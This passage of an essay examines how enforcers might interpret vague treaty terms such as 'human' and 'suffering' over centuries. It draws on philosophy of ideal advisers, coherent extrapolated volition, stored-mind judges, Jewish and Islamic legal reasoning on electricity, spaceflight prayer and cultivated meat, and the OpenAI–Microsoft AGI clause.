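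If concepts in general behave this way, two enforcers with very different training might agree that the copied woman is more like her original than like a pocket calculator, but still disagree about whether she is close enough to count as human, which is the question the treaty depends on. However, *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes how researchers translated between the internal spaces of different networks without any matched examples, which suggests that more than neighbourhoods carries over.

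These networks also learned from data that people produced over roughly the same period, so they are a poor model of two eras separated by a scientific revolution. An experiment in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) is a closer match. They trained many copies of a network to predict the motion of simple physical systems, starting each copy from different random values, and examined what theory each had learned. The networks could combine 172 terms. One trained only on a weight on a spring predicted the weight's motion accurately, but used 42 significant terms where one would have been enough. As the networks learned about more systems, their theories became more alike.

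On textbook problems, the networks settled on one of two standard formulations of mechanics: the Hamiltonian, which describes a body by its position and momentum, or the Lagrangian, which uses position and velocity. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian worked. More evidence ruled out some theories, as happens in the history of science, although two accounts with different basic quantities fit the same data for a while. Some of the agreement was also built in, because Fu and colleagues designed the network to look for theories in which a single function governs the motion.

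*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reviews theorists' suggestions that representations might converge because training favours simple ones and because few can serve many tasks at once. According to the paper, convergence would have to hold for agents with slightly different data, and its extent is unclear.

### Are moral and legal terms natural latents?

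In the world the signatories knew, "human" comes fairly close to being a natural latent. A drop of someone's blood is enough to show that they are human, and a minute of conversation was too, until machines learned to talk. Being human also explains much of why such blood and such conversation go together, but not all, because both also vary with age and health.

The copied woman breaks the redundancy, because her conversation and her lack of blood support opposite conclusions. When kinds of evidence that used to agree start to conflict, the enforcer can tell that the case lies outside the range in which the old concept was reliable, but not which evidence to follow. "Suffering" may be similar. In many animals, cries, signs of stress and attempts to escape tend to occur together, as one would expect if they had a common cause, but the strange mind shows only the avoidance.

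Legal terms such as "territory" depend more on institutions. Nobody can tell whose territory a handful of soil came from by examining it. A treaty map, a land register and a border guard's uniform usually indicate the same country, but only because officials keep them consistent. "Territory" may therefore be a natural latent over records and official conduct, which would last as long as people maintain both. But no register records whose territory a computation is in when it runs on both sides of a border at once.

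*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people on different continents independently form similar concepts for stable regularities in the world, but that the boundaries of high-level concepts have repeatedly shifted as explanations changed. Moral terms seem especially prone to such shifts. In the Isle of Man birching case, neither side had missed evidence that would have settled whether the punishment was degrading. An enforcer might be able to translate a description of the injury into any future science of the body, but would still have to decide whether the punishment was degrading.

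## The view that the signatories' own judgment should decide

On this view, a term covers whatever the signatories would say it covers if they knew about the case and understood it. For example, people who banned degrading punishment may never have thought about birching, but someone could have described it to them and asked whether it was degrading. Their answer is a counterfactual judgment, because nobody asked them while they were alive.

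The signatories' answer can differ from what they meant and from what they were trying to achieve. Under the old meaning of "human", the copied woman probably has to stay where she is, but under the likeliest purpose of the clause she can go. On this view only the signatories' answer counts, and a delegate who signed might give either answer after an hour with the copy, perhaps for a reason that isn't in the record.

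### Questions for an absent lawmaker

The idea is old in law. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that when a law's general words give the wrong result in a case the lawmaker overlooked, the judge should say what the lawmaker would have said if present. In the sixteenth century, the English lawyer Edmund Plowden advised judges to imagine asking the lawmaker about the case and to give the answer they thought they would have heard. The American judge Richard Posner recommended much the same method in the 1980s and called it imaginative reconstruction. Wilberforce's test, which the House of Lords applied to cloned embryos, forbids judges to reason this way.

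Contract lawyers have a version called the hypothetical bargain, in which a court fills a gap with the term the parties would have agreed on if they had negotiated over it. In 1939 an English judge, Lord Justice MacKinnon, imagined an officious bystander suggesting a term during the negotiations. If both parties would have testily replied "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract. In *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015), the UK Supreme Court explained that the question is strictly about reasonable people in the parties' position, not the actual parties. A court can answer that question much more easily, but it no longer claims that these particular parties would have said yes.

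Some contract theorists doubt that courts should always copy the hypothetical bargain. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a court should sometimes fill a gap with a term that one side dislikes, so that parties have a reason to raise the issue when they draft. This can only work for gaps the parties can foresee, so the threat of such a term could not have led the two powers to write a clause about a mind that nobody could yet imagine.

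### Advisers who know more

Philosophers developed the same idea to answer a different question, which is what makes something good for a person. Perhaps it is what the person would want if fully informed, rather than what they actually want, since someone may want to drink from a glass of bleach in the belief that it is water. But crazy88 and a co-author point out in an article on the website LessWrong that a fully informed person going to the cinema would not want to look up the film's start time, while an ordinary person needs to.

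Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith (1994) held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. He also expected all fully rational people to end up wanting the same things, which would make a treaty between rivals easier to enforce.

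*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this approach to what a very powerful AI should do. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. It seems fair to say that Fred really wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew one more fact. In another, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI, and someone wants to know what he would put in a safe AI's code. Fred would need years of teaching to answer. He might write different code depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Yet even today's Fred would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip is.

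Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together", and act on those wishes where they agree. How far to trust the result depends on its spread (how unpredictable it is), its muddle (how much it contradicts itself) and its distance (how hard it would be to explain to people as they are now). All three should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". For example, if people's distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of treasuring cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle get too large, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

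Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, limits it to what most people would predictably want once their wishes were extrapolated. Nearly everyone might agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The proposal may therefore be of little help in treaty disputes, which tend to concern matters on which the parties disagree.

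Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the strategy of giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal mathematically precise. The paper defines the goal as whatever utility function a particular person, represented by a model of their responses, would finally settle on if given a powerful computer and an enormous amount of time to think. Nobody has to run this process, because the AI only has to reason about its result. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. The two powers could define "suffering" in the same way, as the output of a process that starts from their delegates. The word would then have a definite meaning by stipulation, but if the process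 is too long to run, an enforcer could only estimate what the definition implies.

### Minds kept in storage

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have the enforcer ask the signatories for their judgment instead of imagining it. They point out that writing allowed the people who wrote the Bible to influence others for millennia, but that nobody can now find out what those writers would have thought of moral dilemmas created by new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation, a detailed copy of a signatory's brain running on a computer. If nobody can make emulations, it might be an AI system that has discussed difficult cases with the signatories at length and holds a large amount of data about them.

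When a dilemma arises, the enforcer starts one or more of these minds from their stored state, explains the situation and asks for a verdict. The enforcer returns to the stored state for each new dilemma, so earlier cases cannot change a mind's values. The other AI systems that carry out the agreement would defer to these judges instead of each interpreting it separately, because small differences in interpretation could grow into conflict. A single judge would be a single point of failure, so there could be several, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a verdict.

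A newly started mind still has to learn about the case, and what it learns may change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three signs that learning has turned into drift:

- The signatories stated their values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the informed mind now contradicts them. Drift this obvious should be easy to catch with the checks for the other two signs.
- An uninformed copy of the mind hears a short but faithful summary of what the informed mind wants, and is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. The remedy is to have uninformed copies question and supervise informed ones, while limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make an uninformed copy object.
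- The verdict depends on the order in which the mind heard the arguments, or on something else that the mind itself considers irrelevant. The remedy is to start many copies, brief each one differently, and let them compare their conclusions. They could also advise on how to brief further copies.

Some cases may still produce lasting disagreement. An institution that feared drift enough could then pick an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best, and build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from the judges. It could even forbid unnecessary research. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that a value system that turned out to be incoherent "might still remain stable simply by preventing philosophical progress", but they hope few institutions would refuse to investigate such questions.

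Banning the study of minds would be a bad way for an enforcer to keep a promise. If the delegates' idea of suffering was confused, the ban would keep the verdicts consistent but leave the strange mind in whatever states its owners put it into. The two powers presumably wanted to prevent suffering more than they wanted consistent rulings about it.

In the case of the copied woman, stored judges would also be ruling on a right they might want for themselves, since emulated delegates are copies too. If they ruled that copies are not human, someone would surely ask why a copy's opinion should count as the signatory's. The answer is that a copy could preserve a person's judgment without being a person, much as a recording preserves a song without being a singer. But the powers would then be restarting and resetting beings whose status is in dispute. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent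 resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

### The briefing may decide the case

Suppose the enforcer starts 100 copies of a delegate to judge whether the strange mind suffers. Fifty learn how it behaves and then how its circuits work, while the other fifty learn about the circuits first. Of the copies that began with behaviour, 45 say that it suffers, compared with only 10 of those that began with circuits. The copies have done what the scheme asks of them, because the enforcer now knows that the order of the briefing matters.

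It is less clear what the enforcer should do next. A majority of 55 say that the mind suffers, but only because the enforcer divided the copies equally. With 40 copies in the behaviour group and 60 in the circuits group, the same rates would give 48 votes, reversing the verdict. A vote can remove random errors but not an effect of the briefing, because the enforcer has to choose the mix of briefings first. The copies could discuss the case until they agree, but then the result may depend on who speaks first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that the process could greatly reduce arbitrariness, which seems right when most briefings lead to the same verdict.

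The test that uses uninformed copies has a different weakness, which is that it can count moral improvement as drift. A delegate who owned slaves might hear that a better-informed version of himself wants to free them all, and be certain that this version has gone wrong. The test measures roughly what Yudkowsky calls distance, and a long distance may mean that the person has learned a great deal or that someone has manipulated them. Unless the signatories say in advance how much change in their views they would accept, the enforcer has to decide for them.

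Yudkowsky recommended that people acting on behalf of a friend go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what a friend would agree to and too fond of running other people's lives. An enforcer who kept to this limit could use the signatories' judgment about something like the telephone, which takes a few minutes to explain. But the signatories might need an education as long as Fred's to judge the case of the strange mind.

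### Objections to ideal advisers

crazy88 and the co-author set out four objections to ideal advisers that David Sobel raised in 1994. People's views change over time, so each person has many possible advisers, who may disagree. If you can judge some lives only by living them, and living one spoils your judgment of the next, an adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that the adviser could then judge those lives fairly, and thought the process might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that the limited person asking for advice would be better off dead.

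In reply, crazy88 and their co-author propose simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version has to live every life, and the voting combines their views. They concede that no member could compare all the lives, that a random selection might produce a parliament with an insane majority, and that the proposal does little to answer the last objection.

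An agreement avoids some of these problems. The date of signing gives the enforcer a reason to prefer the delegates as they were on that day, and the delegates need to know about only one case instead of every possible life. But a delegate who has become far more knowledgeable might still look down on ordinary people and let that contempt influence how they read a clause protecting those people.

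Connie Rosati's objection applies more directly to agreements. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argues that what is good for you must connect with what you care about. A fully informed version of you may have changed so much that its wishes no longer have that connection. Rosati also doubted that one person could appreciate every kind of life, because what people can appreciate depends on their characters. If an enforcer trained a delegate to be an expert on alien minds, the delegate might give a well-informed verdict that they would have rejected before the training. The best reply is that the enforcer should teach the delegate only what the case requires, although deciding what it requires is already part of judging the case.

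David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise the adviser. You trust someone with a good watch to tell you the time because there is a correct time for the watch to match. Those who define value by people's attitudes deny that there is any independent truth for an adviser to get right, so it is unclear why an informed attitude should count for more than a drunken one. Sobel replied that an informed desire is directed at the thing as it really is, while an ignorant one may be directed at something that isn't there. In the abstract of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch complains that such theorists rarely let all of our actual responses count.

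Signatories have a good answer to Enoch about facts, because a delegate who promised not to cause suffering would want the enforcer to know how the machine works before ruling on it. This does not justify imagining the delegate as kinder, more patient or more consistent. A power that signed through a hard and suspicious negotiator agreed to terms that negotiator would accept. Yudkowsky's wish to consult the people we would like to be may suit a plan for humanity, but an enforcer who adopted it would hold the power to what a kinder negotiator would have promised.

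The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it may be impossible to say which changes count as becoming better informed. For example, an altruist might learn that a certain novel, which contains no false statements, would turn its readers into egoists. The altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterward that it had opened their eyes. The altruist's present attitudes don't settle whether an ideal adviser, a better-informed version of the altruist, should have read the novel, because people have conflicting views about how they want to change. Asking the adviser is circular, because a thoroughly brainwashed person also approves of the brainwashing. Carlsmith's partial answer is that versions of a person who became informed in different ways may still agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version, for instance, would want to devote all their resources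 to eating bricks. Beyond that, Carlsmith treats these imagined selves as advisers whom the actual person can choose to follow or ignore.

That choice is not open to signatories who died centuries ago. If the enforcer chooses for them, the verdict is partly the enforcer's own. The delegates could avoid this by writing down, when they sign, who will brief the stored minds, what counts as improper influence, and how the enforcer should combine their verdicts. (They could also skip the stored minds and name a future arbiter, whose actual decision would then settle the matter.)

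### Two parties, two answers

The signatories to an agreement may reach opposite informed judgments. Delegates of one power might conclude that the strange mind suffers, while delegates of the other, whose economy depends on such minds, conclude that it doesn't. Smith would expect the disagreement to disappear if everyone became fully rational. Nobody has shown that it would, and Carlsmith's novel suggests that it might not.

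The enforcer could apply a term only where both sides' delegates would agree that it applies, as in the officious bystander test. This respects both parties' consent but gives each a veto. A stored delegate who knows the verdict will bind the power it represents has a reason to be stubborn. The enforcer could hide from the delegates which power owns the strange mind, though a clever delegate might guess.

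Another possibility is to ask what the parties would have agreed if someone had raised the case on the day of signing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ban on such treatment of strange minds would have been worth 10 units to one power and would have cost the other 6. They could both have gained if the first had paid the second t units, where t is between 6 and 10. A standard solution by the mathematician John Nash picks the payment that maximises the product of the two gains,

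(10 − t)(t − 6),

which gives t = 8 and leaves each power 2 units better off. So the hypothetical bargain includes the ban, but it also includes a payment of 8. An enforcer who imposes the ban alone imposes a deal that the second power would have refused. In 1780 or 2080 that payment might have been a province or a concession on trade, and the enforcer may have no authority to hand over either.

If the second power would have lost 12 units from the ban, no payment could have satisfied both powers, and the hypothetical bargain would leave the strange mind unprotected. The calculation counts only the two powers' gains and losses, and leaves out the mind's. Raising the case might also have ended the negotiations. Diplomats sometimes choose a vague word because they could not agree on a clear one, and in that case the powers might have signed no treaty if they had tried to settle the case.

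The order of learning and bargaining also matters. Nick Tarleton, whom crazy88 and the co-author quote, described a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which each person's wishes are fully extrapolated before the resulting people negotiate. Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up together suggests that people should influence one another as they learn. Delegates who learn separately may start negotiating with settled and opposed views, while those who learn together may converge, but perhaps because one side argues better. For a treaty between rivals, it seems safer to inform the delegates together about the facts, hide who stands to gain, and keep the bargaining power each side had at signing, since that is closest to the agreement they made. But the treaty's text doesn't specify which of several joint counterfactuals to use.

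### What the delegates could say about the strange mind

Suppose the enforcer follows that procedure for the strange mind. The delegates learn how it is built, how it behaves, and that scientists have not settled whether it feels anything. If "suffering" has a definite meaning, the delegates can only guess whether the word applies to this mind. Defining the word by their verdict would make that guess correct regardless of what the mind actually feels.

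Perhaps they would need to know what it is like to be in those states. The enforcer could try altering an emulated delegate until it had similar states, but the altered delegate might suffer because of the human parts that remained. If nothing human remained, there would be no reason to treat its verdict as the signatory's.

The delegates could more usefully say what the enforcer should do while it doesn't know. They may have clear views about whether their promise was meant to cover a serious chance of suffering, how large that chance must be, and how much profit an owner should give up because of it. They can answer these questions without understanding the strange mind, and their answers are less likely to depend on the briefing. Yudkowsky's rule that a warning needs less agreement than an instruction would favour stopping the treatment in the meantime, at least if both sides' delegates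 saw a real risk. The owner could object that a pause lasting decades is hard to tell from a ban, and that it never agreed to a ban.

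## The view that a continuing authority should decide, as in Jewish and Islamic law

Training new interpreters is another way to keep an agreement understood, besides storing the delegates' minds. On this view, no text or method can settle how an enforcer should apply "human" a thousand years from now. Words remain usable that long only if a body of interpreters teaches its successors and has rules about who may decide. The signatories would choose the first interpreters and the procedure, and leave the answers to the interpreters.

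Religious law has the longest record of letting a continuing authority decide. Rabbis still apply a list of Sabbath rules from about 200 CE, and Muslim jurists have applied seventh-century rules to prayer on a space station.

### How rabbis and muftis reach a new case

Rabbis derive halakha, or Jewish law, from the Torah, the Mishnah (a legal compilation of about 200 CE) and the Talmud, which records later debates about the Mishnah. *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat* (Nevins, 2012), a formal legal answer for the Conservative movement, notes that the Torah forbids "melakhah" (roughly, "work") on the Sabbath on pain of death but never defines it. The Mishnah gave a list of 39 labours, including sowing, baking, building, kindling fire and writing two letters. Later rabbis mostly traced the list to the building of the tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary, although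 Nevins questions how nomads in a desert could have done so much farming.

Rabbis use analogy to extend the list of labors forbidden on the Sabbath. They forbid watering a plant as a derivative of sowing because both make plants grow. As Nevins states the test, a derivative may work by a different physical mechanism if its purpose and result are the same. The act must usually have a lasting effect, and the person's intention matters. Rabbis have also added prohibitions on their own authority, which carry lighter penalties than the Torah's and give way more easily to other needs. They also give weight to earlier rulings and accepted custom.

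In Islamic law, or fiqh, jurists derive rules from the Quran and from reports of what Muhammad said and did, usually within a school whose earlier opinions they inherit. When they reason by analogy, they mainly look for a rule's effective cause, the feature that makes the rule apply. The Quran forbids wine, and jurists who take the cause to be intoxication extend the ban to other intoxicants. This resembles looking for a treaty's purpose, but jurists generally want a cause they can check. Custom can fill in what a general term requires, and necessity can suspend a prohibition, so a starving person may eat pork. A qualified scholar, or mufti, answers new questions in an opinion called a fatwa.

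### Electricity on the Sabbath

When electric appliances arrived in the late nineteenth century, rabbis had to work out which of the 39 labours forbidden on the Sabbath, if any, covered switching one on. Broyde and Jachter (1991) survey the answers.

The incandescent bulb seemed the easiest case. In the twelfth century, Maimonides classed heating metal to temper it in water as a derivative of kindling, and most rabbis concluded that making a filament glow was kindling too. Rabbi Shlomo Goren objected in 1949 that the metal does not burn, and that Maimonides meant only metal heated to harden it. Nevins finds this convincing, but most Orthodox authorities do not.

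The same electric bulb may count as fire under one rule and not under another. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading authority on electricity in Jewish law, held that lighting a bulb on the Sabbath is kindling. But *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* reports that he argued against using an electric Hanukkah lamp, because the power station generates the current only as the lamp uses it, so the required fuel is not there at lighting.

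A fan has no glowing filament, so rabbis needed another reason to forbid it. Yitzchak Schmelkes, a rabbi in Galicia, had compared sending current into an appliance to putting a new scent into a garment, which the Talmud forbids. Others pointed to sparks in the switch, to extra fuel burned at the power station, or to wires that get warm enough for heating them to count as cooking.

The most influential argument came from Abraham Isaiah Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish after the title of his book. He held that closing a circuit is building. The Talmud already treats fitting together the sections of a whitewasher's pole as building, and closing a circuit likewise turns useless parts into something that works. In his phrase, it brings the appliance "from death to life". He also suggested that closing a circuit might be the "final hammer blow", the labour of finishing a product or vessel.

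Jachter (2014), in *Rav Asher Weiss’ New Perspective on the Use of Electricity on Shabbat*, sets out Auerbach's replies. Auerbach argues that people open and close circuits all day, as they do doors, and nobody thinks that shutting a door builds a wall. Planting a shoot also brings something to life, but the law calls that planting, not building. An act that a person repeats many times a day can hardly be the one that finishes a product. On the scented garment, he replies that the rabbis banned only particular new creations. Broyde and Jachter find that most authorities side with Auerbach about building but still take the Chazon Ish's view into account. Abraham, in *The Prohibition of Electricity on Shabbat*, defends the Chazon Ish by defining building as making a functioning whole out of parts. That answers the comparison with a door only if an appliance that is switched off isn't yet a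 whole.

Auerbach had rejected every technical reason for forbidding a fan, but he still told people not to use one except in great need, because Schmelkes had already ruled on the question and the Jewish people had accepted the ruling. He also noted that most people did not know which appliances contained a glowing filament. LED lamps have since replaced filament bulbs, which removes the only ground for a ban on electric lights that most authorities accepted, yet observant households still do not switch lights on or off on the Sabbath. Nevins rejects a general ban but sees its practical advantages, since even a toddler can learn it and it sets the day apart.

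The reasons still matter when someone wants an exception. Members of a kibbutz asked Rabbi Shmuel David whether they could telephone a vet on the Sabbath about a plague that was killing their chickens. According to Broyde and Jachter, he allowed it if they used the telephone in an unusual way. He thought Auerbach was probably right that there was no violation, and that even if Schmelkes was right, the ban was only rabbinic. This reasoning would have failed if the call had counted as building, which the Torah itself forbids.

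More recently, Rabbi Asher Weiss has proposed a new ground for the old ban. He begins with the conclusion that anyone who is lenient in practice "has removed himself from the community". He then cites a Jerusalem Talmud passage about two rabbis who spent three and a half years sorting forbidden acts into the 39 categories and placed any that fitted nowhere else in the category of the final hammer blow. Weiss infers that they first judged an act to be significant and creative, and only then looked for its category. He considers switching on an appliance such an act, so he places it in the hammer blow category. As Jachter explains, the argument also makes Weiss more lenient about circuits that serve no noticeable purpose. For example, a doctor may carry a phone to synagogue even though walking changes the signal bars on its screen.

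Abadi (2025), in *Teshuva*, rejects the whole ban. Abadi, a rabbi, recalls fellow students admitting, when he asked, that they studied to justify what they already did rather than to find the truth. He lists about two dozen earlier rabbis who doubted or limited the prohibition, and attributes its survival to fear and pressure to conform. He compiled the list to support his case, and many of its entries concern festivals, when the rules about fire are looser. But Auerbach's own ruling supports part of this criticism, since he kept the ban despite rejecting its technical grounds.

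This could partly reassure an enforcer, because the practice stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. But the practice would also have stayed the same if the first ruling had been a mistake. If the first interpreters to consider a copied mind had ruled that it was not human, and everyone had got used to that ruling, a later authority like Auerbach might have refuted their reasons and still classed the copy as not human.

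### Prayer in orbit

Muslims pray five times a day, at times set by the sun, facing the Kaaba in Mecca. In 2007 the Malaysian astronaut Sheikh Muszaphar Shukor flew to the International Space Station during Ramadan. Astronauts there see sixteen sunrises and sixteen sunsets a day, according to The National, so following the sun would have meant eighty prayers every twenty-four hours. The direction of Mecca, or qibla, can also swing by nearly 180 degrees during one prayer, according to the blog Irtiqa (2007).

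Malaysia's space agency and JAKIM, the government's department for Islamic affairs, held a seminar on these problems in April 2006. The outcome was JAKIM's *A Guideline of Performing Ibadah at the International Space Station (ISS)* (2007), where "ibadah" means worship. It tells the astronaut to face the first of these that is possible:

1. the Kaaba
2. the projection of the Kaaba (presumably the point above it at the station's height)
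3. the Earth
4. wherever the astronaut can

The guideline ranks postures in the same way. An astronaut who can't stand upright may stand in any position, then sit, then lie on the right side, then lie flat. If none of these is possible, the astronaut may mark the changes of posture with the eyelids or, as a last resort, imagine the sequence of the prayer. Much of this follows older law, which lets sick people pray sitting or lying down. The guideline also allows for necessity in food, so an astronaut who doubts whether a meal is halal, or permitted, may eat it rather than starve.

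JAKIM kept the requirement of five prayers in twenty-four hours and set their times by the time zone of the launch site, Baikonur in Kazakhstan. The astronaut could fast by the same clock or make up the fast on Earth. On most of the Earth's surface, a "day" is both one cycle of light and dark and a period of about twenty-four hours. In orbit, a cycle of light and dark is much shorter, and JAKIM used the twenty-four-hour period as the day.

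Other authorities made different choices. Dubai's Islamic affairs authority advised Hazza Al Mansouri, the first Emirati astronaut, to follow the prayer times of Mecca. Saudi Gazette's *How do you pray in outer space?* reports the scholar Kamal Abdali's view that an astronaut, like other travellers, need only try to face the right way when starting to pray. The physics of orbits gives no reason to choose Baikonur over Mecca. The disagreement did no harm, because each astronaut needed only one workable answer and nobody else was worse off for it.

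### Meat without slaughter

Cultivated meat has divided authorities who share the same texts. Producers take cells from an animal, an embryo or an egg and grow them in tanks. In the past, meat came from a dead animal, so Jewish and Islamic law could regulate meat by regulating slaughter. Both also forbid flesh taken from a living animal, so authorities must decide whether a few cells count as flesh.

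In September 2021, Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, ruled that meat grown from the cells of living animals is impure and forbidden (NU Online, *2021 NU Munas decides cell-based meat forbidden to be consumed*, 2021). In February 2024, however, Singapore's Fatwa Committee found cultivated meat halal if the cells come from a permitted kind of animal, every ingredient is halal, and the product is clean and non-toxic (Muis, the country's Islamic council, *Fatwa on cultivated meat*, 2024). The committee relied on a maxim that beneficial things are permissible unless proven otherwise. Malaysia's national committee also accepts cultivated meat, but according to a forum post, *Malaysia’s Islamic authority declares cultivated meat can be halal*, the animal must first have been slaughtered according to Islamic law.

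Most Muslims in these three countries follow the same school of law, so distant traditions don't explain the split. But their authorities work in different political settings. Singapore was investing in the technology, and Mothership (2024) quotes the country's minister for Muslim affairs as asking the scholars "not just whether it is halal, but how to make it halal". This doesn't show that the committee bent its reasoning, but an enforcer whose employer had a stake in one answer would face the same suspicion.

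Rabbis have split as well. In January 2023 David Lau, then one of Israel's two chief rabbis, ruled that beef the company Aleph Farms grows from the stem cells of fertilised embryos is kosher and counts as neither meat nor dairy. As Gross explains in *Kosher cheeseburgers*, Lau reasoned that an embryo is separate from its mother, so the cells are not flesh from a living animal, and that nobody regards stem cells as food. But he added that if the company makes the beef look and smell like meat and sells it as meat, people must not eat it with dairy products, partly because the habit might lead them to do the same with ordinary beef. The Financial Times reported that Menachem Genack, who heads the Orthodox Union, a large American certifier of kosher food, said the beef was not kosher because the cells came from a living animal.

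Genack's organisation did certify chicken from another company, SuperMeat, which takes its cells from eggs. Genack said it wanted something that could be "universally accepted" (Intermountain Jewish News). According to the news agency JTA, the organisation classed the chicken as meat because it comes from an animal and looks exactly like meat. But cells that are acceptable in one tradition may not be in another. Smithsonian Magazine describes scholars who found that chicken grown from chick embryo cells was not halal, but that it could be if the cells came from halal meat.

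When authorities disagree, it is sensible to choose a product that fewer of them can object to. Similarly, the owners of the strange mind could look for a design that does the same work without the disputed states, so that nobody would have to settle what "suffering" means. This works only if such a design exists and the owners are willing to pay for it.

The disputes over meat remain open. Chakraborty (2026), in *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*, reports that restaurants in Singapore should serve the steak in 2027. Food regulators' approval does not make it halal, and FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still lists halal compliance among the industry's hurdles. Saudi Arabia is trying to unite the world's halal standards, but is likely to meet religious and political obstacles, according to FoodNavigator's *One halal standard to rule them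 all* (2026). An exporter has to satisfy several authorities at once, even though neighbouring families can each follow a different one.

### The traditions that are left to study

These authorities kept different things constant. With electricity, most Orthodox rabbis kept the practice but changed the reasons for it. JAKIM kept the duty to pray five times a day but changed how to measure the day. With cultivated meat, authorities reached different verdicts from the same texts. These cases are therefore better evidence that a trained body can keep producing answers its members accept than that it preserves what the first authors meant.

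Some communities have tolerated disagreement. Some rabbis allowed people to switch on lights on festivals, though not on the Sabbath. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef disagreed, but advised giving people who followed those rabbis a mild explanation rather than a strong rebuke. In other cases, people have followed separate authorities. The Conservative movement's law committee approved Nevins's answer by 17 votes to 2, with two abstentions, so the movement's members now have an official argument that switching on a lamp is neither kindling nor building. Nevins still forbids cooking with electric heat and saving data to digital memory, because saving data serves the same purpose as writing.

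Survivorship bias can also make continuous interpretation look more successful than it is. Nevins mentions two ancient Jewish works, the Book of Jubilees and the Damascus Document, which contain their own lists of forbidden Sabbath labours, generally stricter than the rabbis'. The communities behind those lists disappeared, and nobody knows how their scholars would have ruled on using a light switch. If twenty sects had each set up a body of interpreters, and war, poverty or conversion had ended nineteen of them, the history of the last would make continuous interpretation look successful even if its interpreters were no better than the rest.

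Selection also operates inside a community that lasts, because people who can't accept its rulings may leave, and those who stay agree more than the original members did. Weiss makes this explicit in the remark about leniency. So the long record shows that interpreters can keep an undefined word such as "melakhah" in use for some eighteen centuries, but it doesn't show how often such arrangements fail.

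### Rivals without a shared faith

Nevins observes that for most Jews today, observance is voluntary. Believers who consult a rabbi or a mufti usually want to know what God requires of them, even if the answer is inconvenient. Rival powers don't share such an aim. The power that owns the copied woman's computer wants permission to keep her, and it can't join another community with a more lenient rule, because the agreement also binds its rival.

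If each power trained its own interpreters, two schools would soon read the agreement differently. A joint academy would avoid that, but the powers would fight over who could study and teach there, since whoever chose the students would influence the meaning of "human" for centuries. Shared belief may not be essential, however. Guillaume's ruling against Nicaragua, which had appointed him, suggests that professional training can sometimes outweigh any loyalty an appointment might create, though this is one case, and both countries had reason to keep using the court.

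A joint academy might approach the copied woman much as rabbis approach a derivative labour. Copying is a different process from birth, so the academy would ask whether the result is the same, and the two powers' scholars could disagree. In a religious community, one view might become accepted over a few generations, or both might persist. The two powers can't wait that long or accept both answers, because the copy either leaves or stays. Their agreement would need to say whose ruling binds them while the scholars disagree.

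## The view that agreements should avoid doubtful concepts

The two powers could have spared their interpreters much of this trouble by choosing other words. A contract drafter might ask why the agreement mentions "human" and "suffering" when it could use terms that a clerk can check. Where no such term exists, the drafters can at least say who will settle the matter later, or promise results and postpone the descriptions until they are needed.

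### The AGI clause

A proxy term is a measurable quantity that drafters use in an agreement instead of the concept they care about. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tried one. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Both companies' interests therefore depended on a rather vague definition. The charter gives no way to measure "most" work, and the work that counts as economically valuable changes as machines take over tasks, because people pay less for work that machines do cheaply.

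According to documents that The Information reported on and Willison quotes, the companies had agreed by 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Accountants can measure profits, but profits are only loosely related to the charter's idea. A company might earn $100 billion from a modest chatbot that carries advertising, and a system that outperformed everyone would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The parties could also disagree about a system's "ability to generate" profits before it has earned any. Inflation makes the dollar a poor unit for a long agreement. At 3 per cent a year, $100 billion in a century's time would buy what about $5 billion buys now.

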